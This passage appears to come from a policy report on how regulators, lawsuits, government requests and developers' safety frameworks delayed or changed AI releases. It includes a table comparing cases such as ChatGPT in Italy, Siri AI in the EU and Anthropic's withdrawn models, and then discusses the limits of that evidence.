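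Apple had also withheld its first set of AI features from the EU in 2024, citing the DMA, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024). It brought them to European iPhones the following spring, while the act was still in force. That is consistent with either a failed attempt to win concessions or engineers needing more time.

Apple released its major software updates on 14 September 2026, but in early December Siri AI was still available in the EU only on Macs, according to trend's *KI-Siri* (2026). John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, said the company wanted to offer the assistant to everyone while protecting privacy.

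For language models themselves, the best figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the US. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU.

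The researchers used public sources to identify the most likely cause of each of 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 (82%) mainly to regulation, especially data protection rules on training with personal data. Nine had other main causes, such as limited computing power or lack of support for a language. These attributions depend partly on what companies chose to disclose.

Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model, and people in the UK never did. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, although European developers could build on the model from the first day. The researchers found no delayed public releases in the first five months of 2026, and no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any earlier delays. But their data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

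The harm from these delays is largely unmeasured. iPhone users in the EU can't use the new assistant, and developers there can't test its features for their iPhone apps. *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (Markeviciute, 2026) points out that the Commission's three-year review of the DMA doesn't appear to contain a quantified comparison of costs and benefits. The review does report gains for smaller browser companies. Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in France and Germany, for example.

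There is a little evidence that regulation delays products. *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a survey by The App Association, a trade group that Apple helps to fund, in which nearly 60% of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products. But 44% of small US companies said the same, so the share reporting delays was only about 16 percentage points higher in Europe.

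These cases are poor evidence about the burden of AI safety rules, because the DMA protects competition and data protection law protects privacy. But they show that a product can be unavailable in a large market for months when a company and a regulator disagree about compliance. Stricter safety rules could have the same effect.

### The cases compared

The table rates how strongly the evidence shows that the named mechanism caused the change. "Strong" means a documented order, rule or test result came before the change and other causes explain it poorly. "Moderate" means the link is likely but other causes could have contributed substantially. "Weak" means the evidence is mainly timing or the company's own account.

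| Case | Mechanism | What changed | How long it took | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Privacy regulator's order | OpenAI cut off access, then added an age check and privacy information | Access returned after four weeks | Strong |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Privacy regulator's intervention | New downloads stopped, and DeepSeek ended some data transfers | Downloads resumed after about ten weeks | Strong |
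| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Public complaints | OpenAI restored the earlier version | Three days from launch | Moderate |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Developer's safety framework | Anthropic added safeguards | In place at launch, with no known delay | Strong for the safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Voluntary government testing | OpenAI fixed two security flaws | One business day | Strong |
| ChatGPT parental controls, 2025 | Injury suit | OpenAI introduced the controls | The month after the Raine family sued | Moderate |
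| Character.AI, 2025 | Injury suits and political pressure | Minors lost open-ended chats | About a year after Garcia sued | Moderate for each, strong for the two together |
| Grok's image editing, 2026 | National blocks and investigations | X restricted edits to pictures of real people | Four days after the first block | Moderate |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Developer's own judgement | Anthropic restricted access | Nine weeks until it released Fable 5 publicly | Weak, because the original plan is unknown |
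| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US export control letter | Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide | Hours to withdraw, 18 days until the order ended | Strong |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Informal US government request | OpenAI began with about 20 partners | OpenAI planned a wider release within weeks | Moderate |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Developer's safety framework | OpenAI delayed the release and strengthened safeguards | Four weeks from the first warning to release | Moderate |
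| Siri AI in the EU, 2026 | EU competition law | Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads | Unresolved in early December | Strong that the law mattered, weak on whether Apple had a choice |

### What the list leaves out

The table can't give a success rate, because it contains only products that changed. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex despite a dispute over whether its own framework required more safeguards, and many other releases went ahead with no public dispute. GovAI's researchers could calculate a percentage because they started with every release they could find. Nobody has a similar list of safety concerns developers considered and dismissed.

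The table also leaves out unannounced cancellations. If lawyers reject a feature at the planning stage, or managers abandon a model because of a test result, the company usually has no reason to tell anyone. Mythos Preview is unusual because Anthropic published so much about a model it wasn't selling. The table therefore probably understates the influence of legal advice, internal tests and the fear of lawsuits.

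Companies also choose which reasons to give. Attributing a delay to safety makes a developer look responsible, and blaming a regulator gives it an argument against a law. Either explanation may be true, but each is more credible when documents or a comparison support it. Admissions that embarrass the company are also more credible, such as OpenAI's admission that it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

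The problem is harder when several pressures act together. Suppose either the lawsuits or the threat of legislation would have been enough to make Character.AI exclude minors. The company would then have excluded them even if one of those pressures had been absent, but would have kept the chats open to them without either. Asking what would have happened without one pressure can therefore make each of them look irrelevant.

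Strong evidence that a mechanism has changed a release does not mean the mechanism is powerful. A government order has a date and a named recipient, so its effects are easy to trace. A safety framework that leads engineers to build safeguards a year before a launch may prevent more harm, but outsiders would see no cancelled release.
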